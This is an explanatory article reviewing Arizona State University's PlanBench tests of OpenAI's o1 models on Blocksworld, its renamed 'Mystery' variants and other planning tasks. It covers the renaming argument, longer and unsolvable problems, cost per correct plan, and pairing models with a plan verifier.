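# Can Reasoning Models Plan? The Arizona State Tests of OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench

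## The planning problems and what they were meant to show

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Programs have done this well for decades. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this training teaches them to plan.

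In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to produce a long stretch of intermediate text before answering. About a week later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* how both did on PlanBench, a collection of planning problems their group at Arizona State University had been using to test language models for two years. The o1 results only make sense in light of what the group already firmly thought those problems showed about earlier models.

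### Classical planning and Blocksworld

PlanBench tests classical planning, the simplest kind, in which the planner knows every relevant fact about the starting situation and every action has one certain effect. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) note in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the October follow-up to the first o1 paper, that the planner has nothing left to find out, so the task requires only reasoning.

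A state is the set of facts true at one moment. An action a has preconditions, prec(a), which must hold before it is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain (the available kinds of fact and action), I the initial state and G the goal. In state s, an action a is possible when prec(a) ⊆ s. It leads to the new state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is s with the facts in del(a) removed and those in add(a) added. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state the previous ones produce and the last state contains G. Researchers write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs read directly.

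Blocksworld is the stock example. A hand rebuilds towers of blocks on a table, one block at a time, using four actions:

- Pick up x: x must be on the table with nothing on top of it ("clear"), and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds x.
- Put down x: the hand must hold x. Afterwards x is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty.
- Stack x on y: the hand must hold x, and y must be clear. Afterwards x is on y and clear, y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty.
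- Unstack x from y: x must be on y and clear, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, and y is clear.

The appendix to the September paper contains a small problem with four blocks. Block b sits on c, while a, c and d stand on the table. Blocks a, b and d are clear and the hand is empty. The only goal is to have c on b. The hand cannot lift c while b sits on it, so it has to unstack b first. It must then put b down, since it can hold only one block. Now it can pick up c and stack it on b. This four-step plan is the shortest possible.

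The same appendix gives two reworded versions of this problem. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the usual words with ordinary but misleading ones. A clear block becomes a "province" object, a block on the table becomes a "planet" object, an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a held block becomes a "pain" object. Where b was on c, b now "craves" c. The prompt states every rule in these terms. For example, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and results in pain. The Randomized version uses strings of letters and digits instead.

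| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Randomized Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b from c | feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
| 2 | put down b | succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
| 3 | pick up c | attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| 4 | stack c on b | overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 |

(The plain prompt actually uses colours: b is the blue block and c the orange one.)

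Most people find the last column unreadable. A classical planner such as Fast Downward, a widely used search program, has no trouble with it because it ignores what names mean. It checks whether an action's preconditions appear in the current state, which only requires telling whether two symbols match. If someone swaps the symbols consistently, the same ones still match, so the states and valid plans don't change. Valmeekam and colleagues report that Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in all three vocabularies, with the same average time per problem. The technique predates language models. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues recount in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that Drew McDermott put disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked for any domain.

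### PlanBench

The Arizona State tests began in the summer of 2022. Most claims about reasoning in language models were then "still somewhat anecdotal" (Kambhampati, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*), so the group tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on problem types from the planning competition. PlanBench grew out of this work and has eight kinds of task, including producing a plan, finding an optimal plan, checking a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change. It contains about 26,250 prompts across two domains, Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain called Logistics, and their disguised versions.

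The long-running comparison between models uses only a small part of PlanBench, a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. These problems are not hard. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each from the set, and 39 of them produced a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were as short as possible.

The marking is automatic. A program extracts the plan from the model's answer, turns it into PDDL and passes it to a verifier called VAL, which runs the plan step by step and accepts it only if every action is possible and the goal holds at the end. If the program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. Any valid plan counts as right, even an inefficient one, so low scores on this test are not a penalty for inefficiency. In one example from the PlanBench paper, GPT-4 gets full credit for a six-step plan that needlessly takes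 a block off another, though four steps would do.

### The argument from renaming

In Kambhampati's view, standard language models, meaning those without o1's extra training, perform "universal approximate retrieval". Whereas a database returns a stored record intact, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from pieces of what it has absorbed, and the result may be wrong. When GPT-4 reached about 30% on Blocksworld in 2023, well above its predecessors, Kambhampati wanted to know whether it had started to search for plans or merely had more text to draw on. He compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it may have had to reason, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised.

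Disguising the names was meant to separate the two. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Renaming changes nothing that bears on how to solve the problem.
2. A system that works out its plan from the stated rules should therefore do about as well under any names.
3. Standard language models do far worse under new names.
4. So they were not working from the stated rules, and their successes on plain Blocksworld came from patterns in text about blocks.

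The evidence for the third step is plentiful. Valmeekam and colleagues ran ten models on the 600 problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. The six strongest on plain Blocksworld solved the following numbers:

| Model | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
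| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |

The best plain score is 62.6%, from Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and no model reached 5% on Mystery. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it returned nothing. Its safety filter flagged a medium probability of dangerous content, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". A good plain score did not predict a good Mystery score. GPT-4 had the lowest plain score of these six models when given no example, but the highest Mystery score when given one.

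The 5% ceiling depends on the prompt. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 54 of the 600 Mystery problems, or 9%, when the worked example gave the state before and after each action. That is still far below its score on the plain problems.

Misleading words such as "feast" and "attack" can't be the main cause of GPT-4's trouble with the renamed problems, since it did no better with random strings, solving none without an example and 12 with one. Its score also shifted when Valmeekam and colleagues kept the usual names and changed only the format. It solved 210 plain problems described in English and 106 described in PDDL. Many of its failures were more than small slips. When the group re-marked its plain Blocksworld plans leniently, ignoring all preconditions and everything an action makes false, about 39% still failed to reach the goal.

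### How far the argument reaches

The first step is true by construction and the third is a measurement. The second is shakier. It holds for Fast Downward, which ignores the meanings of names, but people use those meanings. Kambhampati (2024), in the slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, reports a preliminary study in which five people each tackled one Mystery problem, for $10 plus a $15 bonus if they succeeded. All five did. He takes this to show that people can reason deliberately but often need an incentive to do so. This in effect concedes that new names make a problem harder even for someone who can plan. The argument therefore depends mainly on the size of the drop. A drop from 210 problems to 1 is hard to attribute to the extra effort required, though five people with one problem each are too few to establish how large a drop would be normal.

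The move from the third step to the fourth also overlooks the possibility that a model does track states to some extent, but uses familiar words to help it do so. Such a model would lose accuracy when the words changed, even though it had been doing some planning. Poor scores under renaming show that a model depends on familiar vocabulary, which is a weaker finding than that it does not plan. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses Mystery Blocksworld for this more modest purpose, to test whether models draw on common-sense knowledge and how much worse they perform without it.

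In a later experiment, reported in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens, leaving the problems otherwise identical. They asked Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, to solve them by reasoning through the changes of state. It solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced, 37.5% with three quarters replaced, and 40% with all of them replaced. The model attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions.

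So vocabulary matters a good deal, but pure retrieval of text about blocks does not easily explain a 40% score on problems that no longer mention any of the familiar actions. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for that score is 26% to 55%. The problems were probably also easier than PlanBench's, since half of those in the pool they came from need four steps or fewer. The result doesn't overturn the near-zero scores of 2023 and 2024, but it does show that renaming need not reduce scores to near zero.

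The group's best reply comes from its own experiment. If a model can plan and fails only because the words are unfamiliar, a dictionary should fix most of the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore added one to the Mystery prompt that defined every term. For example, "harmony" means that the hand is empty, and "attack" means pick up a block from the table. They also suggested that the model translate the problem into blocks, solve it and translate the answer back. Language models are good translators, and GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems, so it should have scored close to that, but it scored 10%. This counts against the idea that unfamiliar words were the only obstacle. It shows most clearly that GPT-4 could not reliably combine translating and solving, even though it could do each separately at least some of the time. That is a serious weakness in a planner, whatever one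 calls the underlying process.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a failure that looks even more like retrieval. When given a disguised description of Blocksworld, a model tended to write actions from the ordinary version instead of the ones described. Following the rules in the prompt would not have produced those words.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that the standard models of 2023 and 2024 could not reliably plan from stated rules, and that much of their success on plain Blocksworld depended on familiar words. But renaming those words cannot establish that the models did nothing except retrieve.

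### What o1 was said to be

OpenAI presented o1 as the start of "a new series of reasoning models" and restarted its version numbering at 1 to mark the break. According to the launch post, o1 used reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) and a private chain of thought, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. Users pay for this text but cannot see it. The Arizona State group adopted OpenAI's distinction and called o1 a "large reasoning model". They described earlier models as approximate retrievers and wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner".

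An appendix to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* speculates, and says that it is speculating, about how o1 works internally. It compares o1 to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by reinforcement which moves tend to win. In o1, it suggests, the "moves" would be pieces of intermediate reasoning. Training on huge numbers of synthetic problems with known answers would teach the system which pieces tend to lead to a correct result, and the system might refine those estimates further while working on a particular prompt. The researchers could not check this, because OpenAI hid the intermediate text and warned that it would cut off users who tried to extract it. Their tests did not depend on the speculation, since VAL checks a plan the same way however it was produced.

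## How o1 scored and where it failed

o1-preview did far better than any earlier model, on the plain problems and on the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the same 600 Blocksworld problems as its predecessors and checked its plans with VAL as before. They also tested o1-mini, its smaller and cheaper sibling.

| Problems solved out of 600 | o1-preview | o1-mini | Best standard model |
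|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, no example | 587 (97.8%) | 340 (56.6%) | 376 (62.6%) |
| Mystery, no example | 317 (52.8%) | 115 (19.1%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Mystery, one example | 247 (41.2%) | not tested | 26 (4.3%) |
| Randomized Mystery, no example | 224 (37.3%) | 21 (3.5%) | 0 |

(The September paper prints 41.6% for the third row, but 247 out of 600 is 41.2%. The Randomized score for o1-mini comes from *LLMs and Planning*, the group's public code repository.)

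The Mystery scores matter more than the plain ones because earlier models had solved almost none of the Mystery problems. Even o1-mini, which solved fewer plain problems than LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 23 times as many Mystery problems. Whatever OpenAI changed in training did more than make its models more familiar with blocks.

The Mystery wording had been public since 2022, so o1 might have learned it in training. To guard against this, the group generated new wording from random strings. o1-preview still solved 224 problems, and it can't have done so by remembering text about the strings.

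o1-preview's written answers also look as if it worked from the stated rules. For each action in the four-block Mystery problem, it listed the preconditions, the earlier step that had made each one true, and what the action changed. Its answer to the Randomized version is less tidy. It wrongly says the first action "reverses the relationship" between two objects, when the action only removes that relationship, but the plan still starts with the right three actions.

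The scores also count against o1, however, by the group's own renaming argument. Fast Downward loses nothing when the names change, while o1-preview lost 45 percentage points with the Mystery words and about 15 more with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore credit it with the first real progress on disguised problems, but not with a robust ability to solve them. It also solved 70 fewer Mystery problems when the prompt included a worked example, although examples had generally helped standard models on those problems. The group doesn't explain this.

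### Beyond Blocksworld

The October follow-up added other domains. In Logistics, PlanBench's package-delivery domain, o1-preview solved 94% of the problems, and 52% when the group disguised the names. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, o1-preview solved only 7 of 55 problems (12.7%).

Some mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone. The worker can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a planner has to look ahead before it commits to a move. In Blocksworld, the hand can always take back a block it has stacked. Every solvable Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, so a near-perfect score is weaker evidence of search than it might seem.

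A team at the University of Texas found a similar unevenness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI’s o1 Models*, tested six planning domains with about ten problems each. o1-preview solved every problem in Tyreworld, where the task is to change a car's wheels using the right tools in the right order. With random symbols in place of the names, it solved 20%. It solved nothing in three other domains:

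- Barman, in which a robot bartender mixes drinks
- Floortile, in which robots paint a floor without crossing tiles they have already painted
- Termes, in which robots build structures out of blocks and climb on them as they go

Wang and colleagues found that o1-preview followed constraints better than GPT-4, though its plans often contained redundant steps. They count Barman among the tasks that show this strength. But o1-preview solved no Barman problems, so following individual rules evidently wasn't enough to produce a working plan. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but a fall from 100% to 20% is hard to attribute to chance.

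The October paper also covered scheduling, which means assigning times, places or other resources without breaking any constraint. One test was graph colouring, where no two linked points in a network may share a colour. The others involved travel planning, trip planning and finding a free slot in people's calendars. In a parallel study, the group's Atharva Gundawar had already found that o1 did not do well on two scheduling benchmarks, TravelPlanner and Natural Plan.

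### Longer problems

The group's next test kept the ordinary Blocksworld names and made the problems bigger. The 110 new ones have 6 to 20 blocks, and their shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps, against at most 16 in the original set. o1-preview solved 23.6% of them, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. o1-mini solved one. (The repository lists 10% for o1-mini, but that figure comes from runs in which a verifier sent errors back to the model.)

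A constant error rate per step would not produce such a steep fall. If all 600 short problems had needed only two steps, a success rate of 97.8% would mean getting about 98.9% of steps right. At that rate, a 40-step plan would succeed about 64% of the time (0.989⁴⁰). Most of the short problems needed more than two steps, so the prediction should be higher. Either o1-preview made more errors per step as the problems grew, or something other than length made the second set harder.

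The September paper's appendix shows one of o1-preview's failures in full. Six blocks start in a single tower, ordered a, c, e, f, b, d from bottom to top. The goal is to reorder them as e, f, a, c, b, d. With six blocks and a shortest plan of 20 steps, this problem is at the easy end of the range. The table below compares o1-preview's answer with a valid plan. Each move is two steps, lifting a block and setting it down.

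| Move | o1-preview's answer | Valid plan | Towers after the valid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d to table | d to table | acefb, d |
| 2 | b onto c | b to table | acef, b, d |
| 3 | d onto b | (no move) | acef, b, d |
| 4 | f to table | f to table | ace, b, d, f |
| 5 | e to table | e to table | ac, b, d, e, f |
| 6 | f onto e | f onto e | ac, b, d, ef |
| 7 | c to table | c to table | a, b, c, d, ef |
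| 8 | a onto f | a onto f | b, c, d, efa |
| 9 | c onto a | c onto a | b, d, efac |
| 10 | b onto c | b onto c | d, efacb |
| 11 | d onto b | d onto b | efacbd |

o1-preview's answer breaks at step four, the second half of move 2. The hand is holding b and the answer is "stack b c", but c isn't clear, because e is still sitting on it. VAL rejects the plan at this point.

From move 4 onwards, the answer matches the valid plan exactly. But those moves only work if b and d are on the table, and moves 2 and 3 were supposed to have put b on c and d on b. Move 7 lifts c as though nothing were on it, and move 10 picks b up from the table. Changing step four to "put down b" and deleting the next two steps would make the plan work.

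It would also be as short as possible. Blocks a and e must each move at least once. The other four must each move out of the way before their final places are ready, so each needs at least two moves. That makes ten moves, or 20 steps. The simple method of putting every block on the table and then building upwards uses the same ten moves in a slightly different order, with c going to the table before f goes onto e.

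Here o1-preview had the right general approach but lost track of where the blocks were. The strict marking is still fair, because a robot following the answer would get stuck at step four. One example can't show how many of the other failures were near misses like this.

One test suggests that o1-mini often failed because it didn't come up with a good method, even though it could usually carry one out. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) reports that o1-mini solved 30% of 50 randomly generated Blocksworld problems on the first attempt. When the researchers gave it a handwritten general strategy, it solved 98%. Strategies generated by a model helped less, with first-attempt scores between 32% and 56%.

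### Problems with no solution

A planner should also recognise when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of network security, where an analyst may want to certify that an attacker has no way in. Standard models almost never recognised an unsolvable problem. When OpenAI launched o1, the company's Noam Brown suggested that it could recognise such problems.

To test this, the group took 100 of the original problems and added one more condition to each goal, of the form "x is on y", that made the goal impossible. In Blocksworld the hand can turn any arrangement into any other, so a goal of this kind is impossible only if it contradicts itself. One example asks for c to be on d and d to be on c. Spotting the contradiction takes no search through possible plans. o1-preview got that one right, but it missed most of the others:

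| o1-preview's response to unsolvable problems | Blocksworld | Randomized Mystery |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Gave an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Gave a full, impossible plan | 54% | 79% |

o1 also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable Randomized problems impossible, though it never did so in plain Blocksworld. Since it called only 16% of the unsolvable Randomized problems impossible, that verdict was very weak evidence that a problem had no solution. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, likewise found that o1 tended to conclude that no solution existed. Agents built on other models have mostly erred by failing to recognise unsolvable tasks. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), they recognised 8.9% of unsolvable tasks but called a solvable one impossible only once in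 1,440 attempts.

The prompt probably made o1-preview look somewhat worse than it was. It told the model to find a plan, treat the information given as correct, and answer with nothing else. Under those instructions, an empty plan may have been the closest the model could get to saying that no plan existed. The group marked empty plans wrong, reasoning that an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. Counting them all as right would raise the scores to 46% and 21%, which are still poor.

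Some wrong answers came with false justifications, and the group joked that o1 had moved from "hallucinating" to "gaslighting". In one case, o1-preview counted a goal condition as met because it had been true at some point during the plan, even though it was false at the end. In another, it treated a as being on c because a was on b and b was on c. In everyday English, "on top of" can have that looser meaning, so the researchers rewrote the unsolvable problems in PDDL, which doesn't allow it.

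### What the tests could not separate

The change of format also affects the length test. The group posed the 600 short problems in English and the 110 long ones in PDDL, so the fall from 97.8% to 23.6% combines the effects of length and notation. Notation could matter a lot, since GPT-4 had solved only half as many problems in PDDL as in English. But it can't explain why most of the long problems o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps, because all 110 were in PDDL. The evidence that o1-preview does worse on longer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much worse it does.

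There is a similar doubt about the Randomized score. The main text of the September paper describes those prompts as PDDL, but its appendix shows one in English and the repository labels the whole set as English. If the format did change, that may explain part of the gap between 52.8% and 37.3%. Marking could also have lowered the score. o1-preview didn't always follow formatting instructions, so the group used GPT-4o-mini, a small standard model, to translate the answers into PDDL before checking them. Long random strings are easy to miscopy, and a copying mistake by GPT-4o-mini would count against o1.

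o1-preview may also have run short of room to reason. The group noticed that the amount of hidden text it wrote levelled off on harder problems, and suspected a cap. OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page gives a maximum output of 32,768 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Hidden reasoning counts towards that limit, as Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, explained on launch day. A larger limit was clearly not enough by itself, since o1-mini had 65,536 tokens and solved just one long problem. And the six-block answer above is complete, with an error near the start, which doesn't look like the work of a model that was cut off.

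Chance also affected the scores. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which makes them choose words partly at random, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. This mostly averages out over 600 problems, but it leaves more doubt about the 110 long problems, where the 95% interval for o1-preview's score runs from about 17% to 32%. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between its scores on the long and short problems.

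Finally, these were preview models. OpenAI's *o1* page lists a full version from December 2024 with a limit of 100,000 output tokens, about three times that of o1-preview. The group's journal article, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), still evaluated o1-preview and o1-mini. The full model solved 88% of the 50 problems in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* at the first attempt, but without a run on the 110 long problems, we can't tell from that score how much the larger limit helped.

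## Cost, guarantees and the case for a verifier

The group's second claim is that measuring accuracy alone is not enough. Earlier rounds of PlanBench did not measure efficiency, because a standard model's running time depends only on how much text it writes. o1 writes more hidden text for some problems than for others, and the user pays for all of it, so Valmeekam and colleagues began to report prices and times alongside the scores.

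### The price of a correct plan

The September paper gives one price per model for 100 problems, without separating plain problems from disguised ones. Dividing it by each model's score on plain Blocksworld gives a rough cost per correct plan:

| Model | Cost per 100 problems | Plain Blocksworld solved | Cost per correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | $42.12 | 97.8% | 43 cents |
| o1-mini | $3.69 | 56.6% | 6.5 cents |
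| GPT-4 | $1.80 | 35.0% | 5.1 cents |
| Claude 3 Opus | $1.70 | 59.3% | 2.9 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.44 | 54.8% | 0.8 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.02 | 8.8% | 0.2 cents |

Most of o1-preview's cost came from its hidden reasoning. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) lists OpenAI's October 2024 prices for the model as $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, a hundred times those for GPT-4o-mini. At that rate, 42 cents buys about 7,000 output tokens, far more than are needed for a five-block plan. Users could not limit the number of hidden tokens. The Arizona State group spent $1,897.55 in less than a week and remarked on the irony of using taxpayers' money to evaluate a private company's product.

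o1-preview was also slow. It averaged 40 seconds per problem on plain Blocksworld, 83 on Mystery and 111 on the Randomized version. Fast Downward averaged 0.265 seconds on all three (0.12 in the October paper), solved every problem, and cost practically nothing to run on a personal computer. The September paper calls this a difference of "many orders of magnitude", which overstates it, since the ratio is somewhere between 150 and 420. But it leaves little reason to pay for o1-preview when a PDDL description is already to hand.

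The standard models are cheap, as the last column of the table shows. But nearly half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans were wrong, and a user can't tell which ones without checking them.

### Soundness and completeness

A planning system is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A system can have one property without the other. A program that never returns a plan is sound, and one that prints every possible sequence of actions is complete, because any valid plan will eventually appear among the invalid ones. o1 had neither property, since it returned invalid plans and missed plans that existed.

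Fast Downward is sound because it builds plans only from actions that are possible in the current state. With a suitable search method, it is also complete. If it searches every reachable state without meeting the goal, it has proved that no plan exists.

However, completeness holds only with unlimited time and memory. Five blocks can stand on a table in 501 different arrangements, and 20 blocks in more than 10²⁰. Planners avoid searching most of these by estimating the distance to the goal, but the estimates work better in some domains than in others, and a planner can run out of time or memory before it finds a plan. The guarantee also covers only the PDDL description. If the description omits that a block is glued to the table, Fast Downward can return a plan that is valid under the description but fails in practice.

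Still, a planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so its user knows it has failed. When o1 fails, it usually returns a plan that looks much like its correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy such a system where safety is at stake or mistakes are irreversible. That seems right for o1 on its own, but the argument is weaker for o1 combined with a verifier that catches bad plans, which the group built next.

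### Putting o1 in a loop

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. VAL needs only 40 checks to run a 40-step plan, whereas a search for that plan may have to consider an enormous number of states. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, had already proposed using this difference to make standard models reliable. In October the group put o1 in the standard model's place and called the result LRM-Modulo. The loop runs as follows:

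1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A sound verifier, such as VAL, checks the plan.
3. If the plan is valid, the system returns it and stops.
4. If not, the verifier reports the error, and the system sends that report back to the model with a request for a new plan.
5. If the model uses up its allowance of attempts, the system returns nothing.

For the six-block problem that o1-preview failed, VAL would report that the fourth step, stacking b on c, is impossible because c isn't clear. That report would show where the plan first fails but not the whole repair, which requires putting b on the table instead and deleting the next two steps.

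The loop is sound because the verifier checks every plan before the loop returns it. It isn't complete, because the model may never generate a valid plan. It also does little for unsolvable problems. A verifier would have blocked every impossible plan that o1-preview generated for them, but when a model answers that no plan exists, VAL has no plan to check. Confirming that answer requires a complete planner or a separate proof.

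The October results were mostly large improvements:

| Task | Model alone | Model with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 110 long problems | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Graph colouring, hard problems | 64% | 94% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% |
| Trip planning | 4% | 15.5% |

On the long Blocksworld problems, the verifier loop lowered the cost per correct plan. o1-preview alone produced 26 valid plans for $52.12, or about $2.00 each. With the verifier, it produced 108 for $139.36, or $1.29 each. In Sokoban, the loop raised the number of solved problems from 7 to 24, but the cost per plan also rose, from about $6.13 to $8.47.

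The October paper reports no control in which o1 tried again without feedback, so there is only indirect evidence of how much of this improvement came from the verifier's feedback and how much from simply trying again. Repeated attempts can help a good deal by themselves. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) estimated that reasoning models could score much higher if someone could pick out the best of several answers.

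For Blocksworld, that evidence favours feedback. Suppose every attempt costs the same and has an independent 23.6% chance of success. Seven attempts per problem would then solve about 85% of the problems (1 − 0.764⁷), and a correct plan would still cost about $2.00 on average, because each success would take about four attempts. The loop solved more problems than that and cost less per correct plan. In practice, retries without feedback would probably solve fewer than 85%, because o1-preview succeeded mostly on the shorter problems and its chances on the longest ones must have been well below 23.6%.

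The same calculation gives no such support in Sokoban, where the cost per plan rose. The feedback may have helped less there, or the problems that remained after the first attempt may have been much harder. A verifier's error report identifies which move is impossible, but pushing a box into a corner is a legal move, so the report may not identify it as the mistake.

The loop also depends on a capable model, since o1-mini reached only 10% on the long Blocksworld problems even with a verifier's help.

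### Could a cheaper model do the same?

If the verifier supplies the guarantee, the model inside the loop may not need to be o1. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that their LLM-Modulo tests, run before o1 existed, reached 82% on a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics.

In the October paper's calendar scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini in a loop with a verifier solved 97% of the problems for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70. Calendar scheduling suits the loop because there are a limited number of possible meeting times, so a weak model that is told which guesses were wrong can rule out much of the range. It can't do that with a 40-step plan, which has far too many possibilities to eliminate.

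In their 2025 journal article, Valmeekam and colleagues claim more broadly that other ways of using computation "can do just as well" as o1 at the same price. (Valmeekam's publication list describes the October paper as a version of this article.) Their evidence is a case study, which is enough to show that other methods can match o1 at its price, but not how often they do. They also report that o1 itself improves inside a larger system, contrary to OpenAI's advice to keep prompts simple.

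Other researchers also got strong results from cheap models. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* describes Mind Evolution, a method in which a program scores a pool of candidate answers and a language model combines and revises them. GPT-4o-mini solved none of the TravelPlanner problems in a single attempt but 79.4% with Mind Evolution. Its score on trip planning rose from 9.1% to 48.1%. Both results are higher than those of the o1 loop, but the two teams may have used different problems, and Mind Evolution calls the model many times. It also needs a program that can score the answers, so its results support external checking as much as they support using cheap models.

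*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) poses a harder challenge, because it shows that a verifier loop isn't always the most efficient way to raise a score. It tests AoT+, a prompting method that leads a standard model to write out a search for a plan, including dead ends. Without any external verifier, AoT+ matched or beat LLM-Modulo on Blocksworld, Logistics and two other benchmarks, and LLM-Modulo took more than six times as long on average.

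Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* that prompting methods can work on the kinds of problem used to test them but are neither robust nor predictable elsewhere. Whether or not that holds for AoT+, a better prompt cannot guarantee that a model's plans are correct. The obvious compromise is to use the better prompt and still check the answer with VAL, which adds very little to the cost.

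### Why not just run a planner?

The main objection to the approach is that a verifier needs a formal model of the task. VAL can't check a Blocksworld plan without a PDDL description of the actions, the initial state and the goal. But anyone who has that description can give it to Fast Downward instead of using a language model.

For Blocksworld and Sokoban, this objection seems correct. The 98.2% on long problems is good evidence that o1-preview can use feedback, but it is not a reason to prefer the loop if you already have a PDDL file. Valmeekam and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend classical planners for such problems, with a standard model to translate the task into PDDL if necessary, and suggest LLM-Modulo for problems that have no simple PDDL description.

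Kambhampati and colleagues reply that many tasks are of that second kind. A program that checks whether an itinerary stays within budget and visits the right cities on the right dates is easy to write, but describing every flight, hotel and preference in a language that a planner accepts can be much harder. They therefore reject the view that language models are useful only as translators for other solvers. They argue that the loop can handle looser descriptions of problems and preferences, and that language models can help people write the models behind the verifiers, an arrangement they call "bi-directional".

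This reply is reasonable, but PDDL planners are not the only solvers. General constraint solvers have handled graph colouring for decades without PDDL. If someone can state all the conditions on an itinerary precisely enough for a program to check them, a constraint solver may well be able to find the itinerary too. The loop has a clearer advantage when the checks exist only as ordinary code, or when they cover some of the requirements and leave the rest to judgement. But in the second case, the guarantee covers only the requirements that the program checks.

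The other weakness is that a verifier written with a language model's help may contain errors. If the model leaves out a precondition, the verifier will accept plans that violate it. A person then has to check the verifier, which may still be worthwhile, since one verifier can serve thousands of problems. But the guarantee that a plan is correct then depends on how well that person checked the verifier, just as a classical planner's guarantee depends on how well someone checked its PDDL file.

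It remains unclear how useful the loop is on the tasks where the group most wants to use it. Travel planning reached 65%, a large gain, but trip planning reached only 15.5%. In trip planning, the loop can guarantee that it won't return a bad itinerary, but it returns none for more than four fifths of the requests.

### Prices since 2024

The cost argument has weakened faster than the argument about guarantees. In January 2026, *LLMRouterBench* listed Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.90 per million output tokens, about a twentieth of o1-preview's output price. Prices for flagship models have fallen less. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, gives 2026 list prices per million tokens of $5 for input and $30 for output on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and $5 and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

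At those rates, the roughly 7,000 output tokens that o1-preview used per problem would cost about 21 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 cents with the Qwen model. Actual costs could be quite different, because models write different amounts of hidden text and divide text into tokens differently. DoiT says Anthropic's newer models produce roughly 30% more tokens than its older ones for the same text.

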